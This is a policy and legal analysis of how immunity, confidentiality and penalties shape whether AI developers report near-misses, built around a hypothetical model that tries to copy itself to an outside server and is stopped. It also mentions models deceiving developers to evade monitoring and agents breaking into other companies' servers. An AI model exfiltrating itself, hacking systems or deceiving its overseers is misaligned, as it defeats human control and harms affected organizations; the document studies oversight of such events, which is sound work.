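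Prosecution seems to discourage reporting even when it ends without a penalty. In 1998, a Delta airliner at Amsterdam abandoned its takeoff because a tug was pulling a Boeing 747 across the runway. A Dutch court found three controllers partly at fault but did not punish them. Controllers' reports then fell by 50%, according to the aviation journalist Julian Moxon. In the terms used earlier, the trial itself was a collateral cost, and waiving the penalty would not have removed it.

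Fear can have this effect inside an organization too. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in eight hospital units. She expected the units with better leadership and working relations to have fewer errors, but their recorded error rates were higher. A second researcher, who did not know the results, then visited the units and found that nurses tended to fear blame in the units with low recorded rates. The most likely explanation is that these nurses were hiding errors. However, eight units is a very small sample, and a correlation cannot prove that fear stopped nurses from reporting errors.

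### Three versions of the stopped copy

Reason and Marx wrote about people who work within a system that someone else designed. When a controller passes the substitution test, investigators turn to her employer's equipment, procedures and training. If the regulator is judging the employer, there is no one else to hold responsible for the system's design. An AI developer is in the employer's position because it chooses the model, the test environment, the deadline and the number of people watching.

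*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites the EU aviation regulation as proof that a duty to report can coexist with non-punitive treatment, and suggests a similar approach for the AI Act. But the AI Act's duty falls on companies, whereas the aviation regulation defines a reporter as a natural person and protects reporters because individuals may fear incriminating themselves. Whether a company deserves the same treatment is a separate question. The table gives one way to answer it for different versions of the stopped copy, judging the staff and the developer separately.

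| What happened | Staff | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| The model copied itself by a route nobody could have foreseen | Excuse | Excuse if its precautions were reasonable |
| A manager ignored a known warning to meet a deadline | Excuse unless the manager knowingly accepted a serious risk | Collect at least what it gained by not waiting |
| Staff routinely switched off a safeguard because tests could not run with it on | Excuse | Reduced penalty |
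| One engineer secretly switched off a workable safeguard | Discipline the engineer | Excuse if it had sound controls |
| Managers ordered the safeguard switched off | Discipline the managers | Reduced penalty, still well below the one for concealment |

The substitution test works poorly for the unforeseeable version because there are so few developers to compare. Irregular says four developers had the same misconfiguration, and each could have defended itself by pointing to the other three. Their shared habit may only mean that all four were careless, whereas a habit shared by many nurses suggests a fault in the hospital. A regulator should therefore ask what a careful developer could have done at reasonable cost. Pustozerova and colleagues also point out that an incident can arise from how an AI agent's components interact, even when each component works as intended. That can explain why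 nobody predicted a particular escape, but it doesn't excuse a lack of general precautions, such as having enough staff to stop a test quickly.

After one developer reports a route, others that receive the warning can no longer claim it was unforeseeable. A regulator would have to treat developers as knowing about any warning delivered to them, or some might avoid reading the warnings.

In the deadline version, suppose an engineer warned a week before the test that the model was probing the network, and her manager ran the test anyway to meet a release date. If dozens of similar warnings had led to no incident, the manager may have sincerely thought the risk was small, which would make running the test at-risk behavior. If the manager understood that the model might get out and accepted the danger, running the test was reckless. Hindsight makes recklessness seem more likely, so the investigator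 needs records of what the manager knew at the time.

Patrick Hudson, a psychologist who extended Reason's scheme to managers, observed that people mostly break rules because they want to please. His version separates cutting a corner for the company's benefit from cutting it for personal gain. This distinction makes the manager's conduct easier to excuse but the developer's harder, because the developer set the deadline and stood to profit. EPA's practice of collecting the economic benefit of a violation would suit such a developer.

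Switching off a safeguard is deliberate, so it would fail the FAA's requirement that a violation be inadvertent. But an engineer can break a rule deliberately without intending harm, and Reason's question about whether the rules were workable can shift the fault from her to her employer. The hardest case is when managers gave the order. Full immunity would reward them, but offering no protection would remove the developer's reason to report an event that regulators badly need to know about.

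A reduced fine can solve this if the penalty for concealment is high enough. Suppose that penalty is $300 million and the other figures stay as in the original example. Concealment then costs an average of 0.05 × ($300 million + $60 million), or $18 million, while reporting brings $10 million in collateral costs. The regulator could fine the developer almost $8 million and still leave it better off reporting.

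All of this gives the developer a reason to describe a deliberate choice as a surprise, which again raises Dekker's question of who should draw the line. Denmark's air traffic investigators generally keep working as controllers, which gives them credibility with the people they interview. AI has no obvious equivalent. Engineers from other developers would have the expertise, but they work for rivals, and outside evaluators depend on developers for business. A regulator would probably have to employ its own experts and give them access to the test logs.

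### Whether protection reaches the staff

Protecting a developer does not protect its employees. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), which gives both sides, reports that OpenAI said an investigation found they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

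Korbak said the company's stated reason was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged others from speaking freely about safety.

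Both accounts could be partly true. A developer has good reasons to control security details, even with an evaluator it has invited in, and a researcher could break its rules in good faith. Applying the substitution test would mean judging whether another careful researcher assigned to work with METR would have shared the same material. Outsiders can't judge that without knowing what the three shared.

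A government promise not to penalize OpenAI for the breach would not have helped them, because it would have protected only the company. The EU's aviation rule against reprisals by employers would help more, but it covers information that staff supply through official reporting systems. A conversation with an outside evaluator might not qualify, and an employer could say that it was punishing a breach of confidentiality rather than a report. An AI version would need to treat approved evaluators as an official channel and make the developer show which rule the employee had broken. It would also need an independent body that could examine the confidential material. In this case OpenAI, the employer, decided an outcome in which it had an interest, which is the arrangement Dekker warned about.

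Even if OpenAI was right, other employees may now say less. Dutch controllers became more reluctant to report even though the court had punished nobody. *How to set up a reporting system* (Laursen, 2026) repeats Dekker's point that punishment teaches people to avoid getting caught.

Confidentiality would do little to protect the engineer who can explain why stopping the copy took forty minutes. The European Commission found that people in small aviation organizations could sometimes identify those involved from the circumstances in a report, even after the employer had removed the names. On a team of thirty, her managers would know who she was, so protecting her requires limits on what they can do with that knowledge.

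## Use immunity and limits on reports as evidence of breach

A government that is unwilling to waive the penalty for a near-miss may still offer use immunity, which bars it from using a developer's report as evidence against that developer. The value of this protection to the developer depends on how much other evidence exists and whether officials may use the report to find that evidence.

### Kinds of immunity

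US law developed these distinctions for witnesses in criminal cases. The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to give testimony that could incriminate them, but for many offenses the only useful witnesses are people who took part. Legislatures have therefore long traded immunity for testimony. Under an English gambling law of 1710, for example, a loser could sue the winner, and a winner who answered the charge and returned the money escaped further punishment.

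Suppose an embezzler tells prosecutors where he hid a second set of accounts. If he has transactional immunity, they cannot prosecute him for the embezzlement. If he has only use immunity, they cannot use his statement against him, but they can collect the accounts and use those to convict him. If he also has derivative-use immunity, they cannot use the accounts either, because his statement led to them. They could still convict him with bank records they already had.

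*Kastigar v. United States* (1972) is the leading U.S. Supreme Court decision on how much immunity a witness must receive. In 1892 the Court had rejected a statute that gave only use immunity, because prosecutors could still use the testimony to search for other evidence. Congress switched to transactional immunity the next year, and then to use and derivative-use immunity in 1970. Kastigar and others refused to testify under the new law before a grand jury in California, and a judge held them in contempt.

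The Court ruled against them by five votes to two. It reasoned that the Fifth Amendment protects people from being convicted through their own compelled words but has never protected them from prosecution. Immunity must therefore leave a witness in substantially the same position as if he had stayed silent, and derivative-use immunity does so. The Court also held that once a defendant shows he testified under immunity, prosecutors must prove that their evidence comes from a legitimate source "wholly independent" of what he said.

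Justice Marshall, dissenting, doubted that this burden would protect anyone. Only the prosecutors know how they found their evidence, so a witness who suspects that they followed up his testimony has little chance of proving it. Even an honest prosecutor cannot be sure that nobody among the hundreds of people working on an investigation used the testimony. Justice Douglas, also dissenting, quoted a colleague's argument that transactional immunity avoids the problem, because a court only has to decide whether the charge relates to the testimony.

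A later case suggests that the burden can also be too heavy for prosecutors. In 1987 Oliver North, a White House aide, testified to Congress under immunity in televised hearings on the Iran-Contra affair. Prosecutors took care to avoid his testimony, and a jury convicted him in 1989. But an appeals court set the convictions aside because witnesses might have drawn on what they had heard him say, and prosecutors dropped the case in 1991. Derivative-use immunity can therefore leave the reporter with too little protection or the government with too little room to prosecute, and neither side can easily predict which.

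### Why a company needs a statute or an agreement

*Kastigar* does not protect an incorporated AI developer, because the Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination. The government can therefore demand a company's logs and internal messages without offering immunity. Under *Braswell v. United States* (1988), an employee in charge of company records must hand them over even if they incriminate her, but prosecutors may not use the fact that she produced them as evidence against her personally.

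The engineer who knows why stopping the copy took forty minutes has a privilege against self-incrimination for her own testimony. If she refused to explain, prosecutors could give her derivative-use immunity and compel her to answer, then use her answers against her employer, because the immunity covers only the witness. It also applies only in criminal cases, so it doesn't cover a regulator's civil fine or a customer's lawsuit, which an AI developer is more likely to face.

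A company that wants its report kept out of evidence needs a statute or an agreement, such as the leniency letters that cartel members receive. An agreement normally binds only the authority that signs it, while a federal statute can bind every regulator and court in the country. This difference matters to a developer that could face several federal agencies and fifty state attorneys general.

### Secrecy is a separate protection

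Confidentiality and immunity are separate protections, though people often treat confidentiality as a form of immunity. An agency can keep a report secret and still fine the developer based on it, or promise never to use a report against the developer and still release it to anyone who asks.

A confidentiality rule stops officials from passing the report on, and an exemption from public-records law stops journalists and competitors from obtaining the agency's copy by request. But a plaintiff can still demand the developer's own copy in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side has to hand over relevant documents, unless a privilege or a statute protects the report from discovery.

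Developers also worry about losing protection they already have. Communications between a company and its lawyers are normally privileged, but a company that shares its lawyers' analysis with the government can lose the privilege. A statute can provide that including this analysis in a report doesn't waive the privilege.

### Three American statutes

Congress has combined these protections differently in three laws. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 covers hospitals and other healthcare providers that send information about errors to patient safety organizations, outside bodies that collect and analyze it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the Sharing Act) covers companies that share signs of cyber threats with the government or with each other. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) covers reports of cyberattacks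 to the federal cybersecurity agency CISA.

| | Patient Safety Act | Sharing Act | CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Material prepared for a patient safety organization | Threat indicators and defensive measures | The report, and documents created solely to prepare it |
| Use by regulators | Barred from evidence in administrative proceedings | Barred for regulating lawful activities | Barred if the information came solely from the report, with one exception |
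| Use by prosecutors | Only if a judge finds evidence of a crime that is not reasonably available elsewhere | Allowed for listed offenses | Allowed for investigation, but the report is not admissible |
| Use by plaintiffs | Barred from discovery and evidence | No bar on discovery, though nobody can sue over the act of sharing | Barred from discovery and evidence |
| Public-records requests | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
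| Underlying facts in other records | Open to discovery | Open to discovery | Open to discovery |

The Patient Safety Act gives the broadest protection against outsiders, and its limits have produced the most litigation. The protection doesn't cover medical records, billing records or anything else that exists separately from the provider's safety reporting system, so a hospital can't hide a patient's chart by sending a copy to a patient safety organization. The hard cases concern documents that serve two purposes. In 2012 an Illinois appeals court refused to let the state's licensing department obtain Walgreens' reports of medication errors by three pharmacists, because the company had prepared them for its patient safety organization.

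Other courts have given less protection to records that state law required anyway. Kentucky's Supreme Court ruled in *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014) that a hospital could not use the Act to withhold information that state rules required it to collect. Florida's Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), which involved a state constitutional amendment giving patients access to records of adverse medical incidents. But in a 2024 case involving the Florida hospital group BayCare, a federal appeals court ruled that a document can qualify for protection even if the provider also uses it for something else. A hospital that writes up an error therefore cannot be sure the document will stay private.

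AI developers would face the same uncertainty under a law modeled on the Patient Safety Act. If another law required them to record every containment failure, courts might treat the record as an ordinary regulatory document and let plaintiffs obtain it. A legislature that wants both compulsory records and protected reports has to specify which documents belong in each category.

### The Sharing Act and its expiry date

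The Sharing Act protects a narrower kind of information, and less completely. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security § 1504*, the government may use what companies share to prosecute several kinds of crime, including offenses under the federal computer fraud law. A developer whose model broke into another company's server could face liability under that law. The bar on regulatory use also covers only "lawful activities", so it would not protect a developer when the near-miss itself broke a rule.

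The protection from lawsuits, which appears alongside the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security § 1506*, covers monitoring systems and sharing indicators. A customer could not sue a developer over a warning that named the customer's vulnerable software. But if the vulnerable test environment had caused damage, the victim could still sue over that damage and seek the warning in discovery.

The Sharing Act is due to expire on December 11, 2026. Its original ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025, and it lapsed until November 12. It lapsed again for several days after January 30, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that a further stopgap runs to the December date and that banks, utilities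 and other industries have asked Congress to extend the protections through 2035. Senator Rand Paul has blocked a long-term renewal because he wants it to include limits on government pressure over online speech.

If the law lapses, information that companies shared while it was in force stays protected, but information they share during the lapse is not. One of the bills to renew the law would have retroactively protected information shared during the 2025 gap, but companies deciding at the time whether to send a warning could not rely on a bill that had not passed.

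The lapses offer a rough test of whether the protections matter. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, says he has not seen much change in sharing since the long-term authority ended. He also thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged other organizations from starting to share or from sharing more (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). The alliance's members had routines and mutual trust before the first lapse, and they probably expected Congress to restore the law. AI developers have shared much less about their near-misses, so they are more like the organizations that had not yet started sharing.

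### CIRCIA's stronger shield

CIRCIA comes closest to what an AI developer would want. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security § 681e* keeps the report out of evidence and discovery in any federal, state or local proceeding. It also preserves privileges and trade secret protection, and bars lawsuits based solely on the submission. CISA must remove the reporter's identity before it shares information from the report with infrastructure operators or the public.

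The limit on regulators is close to derivative-use immunity because it covers the information in a report as well as the report itself. An agency that learned of an attack solely from the report may not use that information in an enforcement action. But the U.S. Code does not require the agency to prove it had an independent source, as prosecutors must under *Kastigar*. It also exempts any agency that expressly accepts reports to CISA as meeting its own reporting rules. Many companies have asked the government to align those rules so they can file one report instead of several. An agency that agrees to accept CISA reports may become free to use the information in enforcement, although the report itself would remain inadmissible.

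CIRCIA restricts prosecutors less than it restricts regulators. Prosecutors may use a report to investigate any offense arising out of the incident, and then present whatever evidence they find. This makes sense when the reporter is the victim of a hacker and prosecutors are looking for the hacker. But when an AI developer reports hacking by its own model, the developer may also be the suspect, and prosecutors may use its report as a lead against it.

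CIRCIA also fits near-misses poorly because its definition of a cyber incident excludes events that threatened a system without compromising it. A developer therefore could not count on the law's protection when reporting a failed attempt.

The duty to report is not yet in force either. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and it was still there on November 10 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). The rule will require covered companies to report a qualifying incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report, though other organizations may do so voluntarily. The rule's text is not public, and it is unclear how far CISA changed its 2024 proposal, according to the law firm Wiley (2026, *Last Call for Public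 Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*).

The administration is considering wider protection. In November, its AI task force discussed how infrastructure companies could disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*).

### The European rule on notification

The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022 requires companies in important sectors to give an early warning of a significant cyber incident within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Under Article 23, the mere act of notifying does not increase the company's liability.

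Under the directive, the mere act of notification does not increase a company's liability. This rule resembles CIRCIA's ban on lawsuits over the submission of a report, but the directive has no counterpart to CIRCIA's ban on using the report as evidence. If a company's notice reveals that it ignored a known flaw, the authority can fine it for ignoring the flaw. The company would have difficulty arguing that its liability has "increased" because nobody would have known without the notice, since the rule refers only to the mere act of notification and the fine is for the poor security that the notice described.

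Unlike CIRCIA, NIS2 explicitly covers near-misses. Article 30 lets companies report them voluntarily and provides that reporting creates no additional obligations for them. The article does not affect criminal investigation or prosecution. A European version for AI could keep this coverage and add a rule on the use of reports as evidence.

### What the logs would prove

Suppose the law prohibits letting a model copy itself to an outside server, and the developer that stopped the copy sends a regulator a full explanation. Transactional immunity would rule out any penalty. The table shows which evidence the regulator could use under the other two kinds.

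| Evidence | Use immunity | Derivative-use immunity |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's written explanation | Not usable | Not usable |
| Server logs that the regulator requests after reading it | Usable | Not usable |
| Staff messages found the same way | Usable | Not usable |
| A complaint the outside server's owner had already sent | Usable | Usable |
| Logs from an inspection scheduled before the report | Usable | Usable if the regulator can prove that the report did not guide the inspectors |

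The server logs would probably show when the model began sending files, when an alert went off, who acknowledged it and when somebody cut the connection. These records are enough to prove that the copying lasted forty minutes, but they would not show whether the engineer on duty misunderstood the alert, lacked the authority to stop the test or was waiting for a manager to call back.

Use immunity protects a developer better if the penalty depends on fault than if the law punishes the event itself. Under a strict prohibition, the regulator can prove a breach from the logs alone, without the developer's explanation of what happened. If the regulator must prove recklessness, that explanation may be the best evidence available. The explanation is also what other developers most need to read, so there is a good case for protecting it even if the logs can still be used as evidence.

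In the earlier example, a developer that conceals a near-miss expects to lose $4 million, including $1 million from the 5% chance of a $20 million penalty. If a regulator that has read a report has a 50% chance of proving the case from other records, a developer that reports with use immunity alone faces an expected penalty of $10 million. It would therefore stay silent even if reporting had no collateral costs.

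If derivative-use immunity works perfectly, it returns the expected penalty to $1 million, because reporting does not change the chance of independent evidence. This is the *Kastigar* standard in financial terms, and $1 million is also what Kaplow and Shavell's formula would charge someone who confesses. The developer would then report if its collateral costs were below $3 million, compared with $4 million under transactional immunity.

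In the example, the collateral costs are $10 million, so neither kind of immunity is enough without some limit on lawsuits. If $7.5 million of that came from lawsuits that depended on the report, barring the report from discovery and evidence would reduce the collateral costs to $2.5 million, and the developer would then report under derivative-use immunity. A bar on use by plaintiffs is worth far more to this developer than moving from derivative-use to transactional immunity.

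### When the report is the only lead

Derivative-use immunity works best when the authorities were already investigating, because they can then show what they knew before the witness spoke. In the case of the stopped copy, the regulator knew nothing before the report, so almost everything it later learns about the event will have come from the report in some way.

The developer in practice has transactional immunity if courts enforce the rule strictly, but little more than use immunity if they accept the regulator's word that it found the logs in a routine inspection. Marshall's objection is especially strong here because an AI regulator would probably have only a few people able to interpret a model's test logs. The same expert might read the report and inspect the developer a few months later, and she could not forget what she had read.

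A developer could also abuse the rule. If its managers suspected that an employee was about to go to the regulator, they could quickly report everything they knew and then claim that any later evidence derived from the report. Regulators can guard against this by recording and sealing what they already hold when a report arrives. A complaint already on file from the employee would then remain usable.

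Separating the people who receive reports from those who bring cases would also help. The FAA does this by sending pilots' reports to NASA. The Sharing Act has weaker controls that an AI law could easily copy. It requires procedures for auditing how officials handle shared information and for punishing those who knowingly misuse it. It also requires inspectors general to report how often the government has used such information in prosecutions. A log of who opened each near-miss report, and when, would give a developer some evidence to challenge a regulator's account.

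No arrangement of this kind can remove all doubt about whether evidence was derived from a report. If the government expects to have almost no independent evidence of events like the stopped copy, it gives up few winnable cases by granting transactional immunity, and both sides avoid a dispute over where evidence came from. Derivative-use immunity makes more sense for events that leave traces with other companies, because the government could still use those traces to seek a penalty.

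Whichever kind of immunity a government chooses, it should still be able to use a report as evidence that the report itself was false. For this reason, the federal immunity statute does not protect perjury or false statements. Without a similar exception, a developer could describe a deliberate shortcut as an accident and be immune for that false statement too.

### Proof, inspection and warning

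Suppose states agree to make self-copying a red line and create a body to enforce the agreement. When a developer reports a self-copying attempt that was stopped, that body could use the report to prove a breach, justify an inspection, or warn other developers. Each use affects the developer differently, and a rule that only calls reports "protected" leaves it unclear which uses are allowed.

Using a report as evidence of a breach gives developers the most reason not to report. It also adds little to enforcement in the long run, since a body that punishes developers based on their own reports will soon receive fewer of them. An agreement could bar this use and still allow penalties based on other evidence.

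Inspection is harder, because a body that cannot act on a report of a dangerous model has little reason to collect reports. But if inspectors can arrive the next day and use whatever they find to establish a breach, the developer has only use immunity, and in the example above it would have done better to say nothing. The solution is to let inspectors check that the copy really was incomplete, that nothing remained on the outside server and that the repair worked, but to bar the use of their findings to punish the reported event.

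The bar on using a report as evidence should cover only the event that the developer reported. If inspectors looking into one stopped copy found records of three more, they could use those records without restriction, so the developer would have a reason to report all four before the inspection.

A warning poses the least risk to the developer if it describes the failure without naming the developer. CIRCIA requires CISA to review each report immediately and, when a report is connected to a continuing threat, to send out anonymized threat information quickly. But readers could often still trace an AI warning to its source, so a rule should also stop regulators and plaintiffs from using the warning itself as proof that the developer was at fault.

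Under the Sharing Act, a company that receives a threat indicator has no duty to act on it, which encourages companies to accept warnings. That rule would be too generous for a red line, because a developer that has received a warning can no longer call the same kind of escape unforeseeable. Recipients could be exempt from liability for failing to pass the warning on, but an enforcement body should be able to consider what they knew.

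### What victims and the public lose

Critics argue that these protections let companies hide the facts from the people they have harmed. The usual reply is that a statute protects the report but not the underlying facts. CIRCIA, for example, protects only the report and records created solely to prepare it. A plaintiff can still demand the logs, question the engineers under oath and hire an expert to work out what happened.

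Working out what went wrong from the underlying records costs a plaintiff much more than reading the company's own explanation would. A patient whose hospital withholds its analysis of an error still has the medical chart, but may need to pay specialists to find out what the hospital already knows. Reconstructing an AI model's behavior from its test logs could be even more expensive, and the developer may be the only one with the model needed to repeat the test.

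The reply is weakest when people don't know that anything happened, because they can't request the logs of an event they have never heard of. The organizations that Anthropic's models had broken into learned about it because Anthropic told them, and a confidential report to a regulator would not have informed them. Protection for a report should therefore never replace a duty to notify anyone whose systems, data or money the event actually affected. The notice could state what the model did to them and leave out the analysis of why.

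CIRCIA's "sole purpose" test may also distort how developers investigate. It protects a report written only for CISA, but not an engineering review written to help staff fix the problem. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the developer to put frank conclusions in the report and keep the internal review vague. The regulator would then learn more than the engineers who have to prevent the next escape. The BayCare ruling avoids this problem by protecting documents with more than one purpose, but it lets companies withhold more from plaintiffs.

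Secrecy about a true near-miss does little harm to victims, because there are few or none. The public still has an interest in knowing how often models nearly escape and whether a particular developer keeps having the same failure. A regulator could publish counts and anonymized descriptions every few months, but voters and customers would not learn which company to distrust. That is a real drawback of secrecy, though without secrecy the reports would not exist.

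Wei and Heim conclude that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to call for opposite designs. They suggest building separate systems. For AI, near-misses could go to a body that learns from them and cannot punish anyone, and events that caused harm could go to a regulator with full powers. But a developer might not know at first which kind of event has occurred. If the stopped copy later turned out to have left a working fragment on the outside server, the developer would need to be able to make a second report without losing protection for the first.

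All of this depends on the logs surviving. If a developer deletes its test records after ninety days, its report may soon be the only account of those forty minutes, and a rule that shields the report would then also hide the facts. A legislature that protects reports must therefore require developers to keep the underlying records for at least as long as anyone could bring a claim.

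## What AI reporting rules and proposals offer a developer that reports

By December 2026, California, New York and the European Union had passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report serious failures. None of these laws gives developers anything in return for reporting, and they cover very few near-misses. A developer that stops a dangerous test in time therefore usually has no duty to report it and no protection if it reports.

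### Duties in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its amended definitions closely follow California's. The EU's AI Act requires reports from providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines for developers that sign it.

| | California | New York | EU |
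|---|---|---|---|
| Event that triggers a report | "Critical safety incident": mainly death, injury or catastrophe | Much the same as California | "Serious incident": death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Two to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
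| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Near-misses | Only some cases in which a model deceives its developer | Much the same as California | None |
| Immunity for the reporter | None | None | None |

California officials said that the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research institute GovAI. That fits SB 53, which requires a developer to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a loss of control over the model only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A developer must also report harm from a catastrophe, meaning a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1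 billion in damage. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents took test answers from a database and injured nobody.

SB 53 requires a developer to report some deception by its models even if no one is injured. The model must have deceived the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI was testing hacking skill rather than deception, so the exception for evaluations might not have applied. But a model can break out of an isolated environment without deceiving the developer, and the breach would also have had to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

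Whether the developer had to report the stopped copy would therefore depend on how the model behaved, not on the forty minutes that staff needed to stop it. The developer might have to report it if the model disguised the transfer to get past a monitor, but would have nothing to report if the model sent the files through an open connection.

Information about the event could still reach California through the risk summaries that large developers must send to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These cover the developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, but don't have to describe any particular event. The law, as published on Counsel Stack, requires the office to restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

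In Europe, the Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights to an outside server. A completed copy might therefore be reportable, but an attempt that staff stopped has led to none of the harms in the AI Act's definition. GovAI says EU rules did not require an independent investigation of the Hugging Face breach or routine sharing of its lessons with other developers. It recommends extending mandatory reporting to near-misses and to failures during training, evaluation and internal use. Wei and Heim's working definition of an incident also includes near-misses.

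Whether a developer reports also depends on the size of the penalty for failing to report. If California's maximum of $1 million replaces the $20 million penalty in the earlier example, concealment costs 0.05 × ($1 million + $60 million), or about $3 million. Reporting still costs $10 million, so the developer stays silent. For a developer with $30 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum is $900 million, and concealment costs $48 million. That developer would report even if the regulator also fined it $20 million for the event itself. The EU penalty is therefore large enough to change the decision, but it doesn't apply to near-misses.

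California's SB 53 offers developers confidentiality. It exempts incident reports from public-records requests, although the Office of Emergency Services may share them with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. The law doesn't stop the attorney general from using a report as evidence, or a plaintiff from demanding the developer's own copy. Employees who work on safety get more protection than the developer does, because the law bars retaliation against them for reporting catastrophic dangers.

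EU officials must also keep trade secrets confidential. When national authorities set fines under Article 99 of the AI Act, they must consider whether the company notified them of the infringement. Article 101, which governs the European Commission's fines on providers of general-purpose models, doesn't list that factor. The Commission could still be lenient toward a developer that reported itself, but the developer could not count on it.

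### From a demand to an offer in Washington

The White House demanded reports from AI developers before offering them anything in return. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers about late notification in the same week that it adopted its charter, as Gold (2026) reported on October 15 in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and one of its vice chairs, was to build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force has until mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI.

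No statute set a penalty for ignoring the October demand. The administration had other ways to press developers, including export controls, as speakers at a technology policy conference pointed out in August (Miller, 2026, *US federal, state officials fighting AI cyber threats with existing laws*). The administration had not promised to spare developers that reported on time.

The task force met again on November 12, and accounts differ on whom it wanted to protect. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) relies on an administration statement that covered two groups separately. For AI developers, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. For critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, members discussed ways to encourage disclosure of vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of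 legal consequences. Constantin divides the proposals the same way.

Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's news page, says instead that the task force advised agencies to limit AI companies' regulatory liability for at least 12 months. Officials reportedly thought older standards for taking action discouraged companies from sharing information. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026), from a French technology outlet, also says the task force urged regulators not to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks.

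Reuters is the better source for what the administration said publicly. Emergent relies on an unnamed official and says the meeting was on a Thursday but dates it to November 14, a Saturday. The official may have described advice that was not in the statement, but developers could not rely on unpublished advice. In mid-November, the only legal protection in the administration's public statement was for companies that run critical infrastructure.

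The plan reported in December is broader. *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026), a South Korean article that cites Bloomberg, reports that the administration intends to send agencies a presidential memorandum on a safe harbor for reporting cyber threats. Under the memorandum, agencies would review their policies so that they can limit the liability of people and companies that voluntarily report a vulnerability or incident to repair or prevent harm. This would include incidents that current law doesn't require anyone to disclose. An official said companies would still be responsible for cleaning up and preventing a recurrence, much as they are under EPA's Audit Policy.

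This description covers people and companies in general. A developer whose model broke into another company's servers could apparently qualify, and so could that company. The stopped copy might qualify if the model had exploited a software flaw to reach the outside server. A model that lied to its evaluators or sent police a false tip would be much harder to present as a cyber threat.

Agencies would have 12 months to put measures in place, which may explain the 12 months in Emergent's account. A developer that reports during that time would be relying on policies its regulators have not yet written. The memorandum is also meant to extend the protections of the 2015 information-sharing law, but a president cannot extend a statute by memorandum. Even if agencies decide not to use their own enforcement powers against a developer that reports, a customer could still sue it.

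### What prosecutors offer

On December 3, the Justice Department published guidance on how prosecutors should judge compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026) quotes an official who recommended limiting the authority of AI agents, monitoring their effects in real time and welcoming independent testing. The article doesn't mention any new immunity for companies that report themselves.

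The department already had a self-disclosure policy for corporate crime. Under the Criminal Division's May 2025 revision, prosecutors decline to charge a company that voluntarily reports misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, if there are no aggravating circumstances. The company still gives up its profits from the misconduct and compensates victims. It must report reasonably promptly, before the department knows about the misconduct and before an investigation or exposure is imminent. If an employee reports the misconduct both internally and to the department, the company can still qualify by reporting within 120 days of the internal report.

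The new guidance could affect who benefits from this policy, because fixing the problem includes having an effective compliance program. A developer that reported the stopped copy would be in a stronger position if it had already limited what its agents could do and assigned people to watch them. Prosecutors would then treat those precautions as evidence in its favor, as Pfaff and Sanchirico recommended for companies that investigate themselves.

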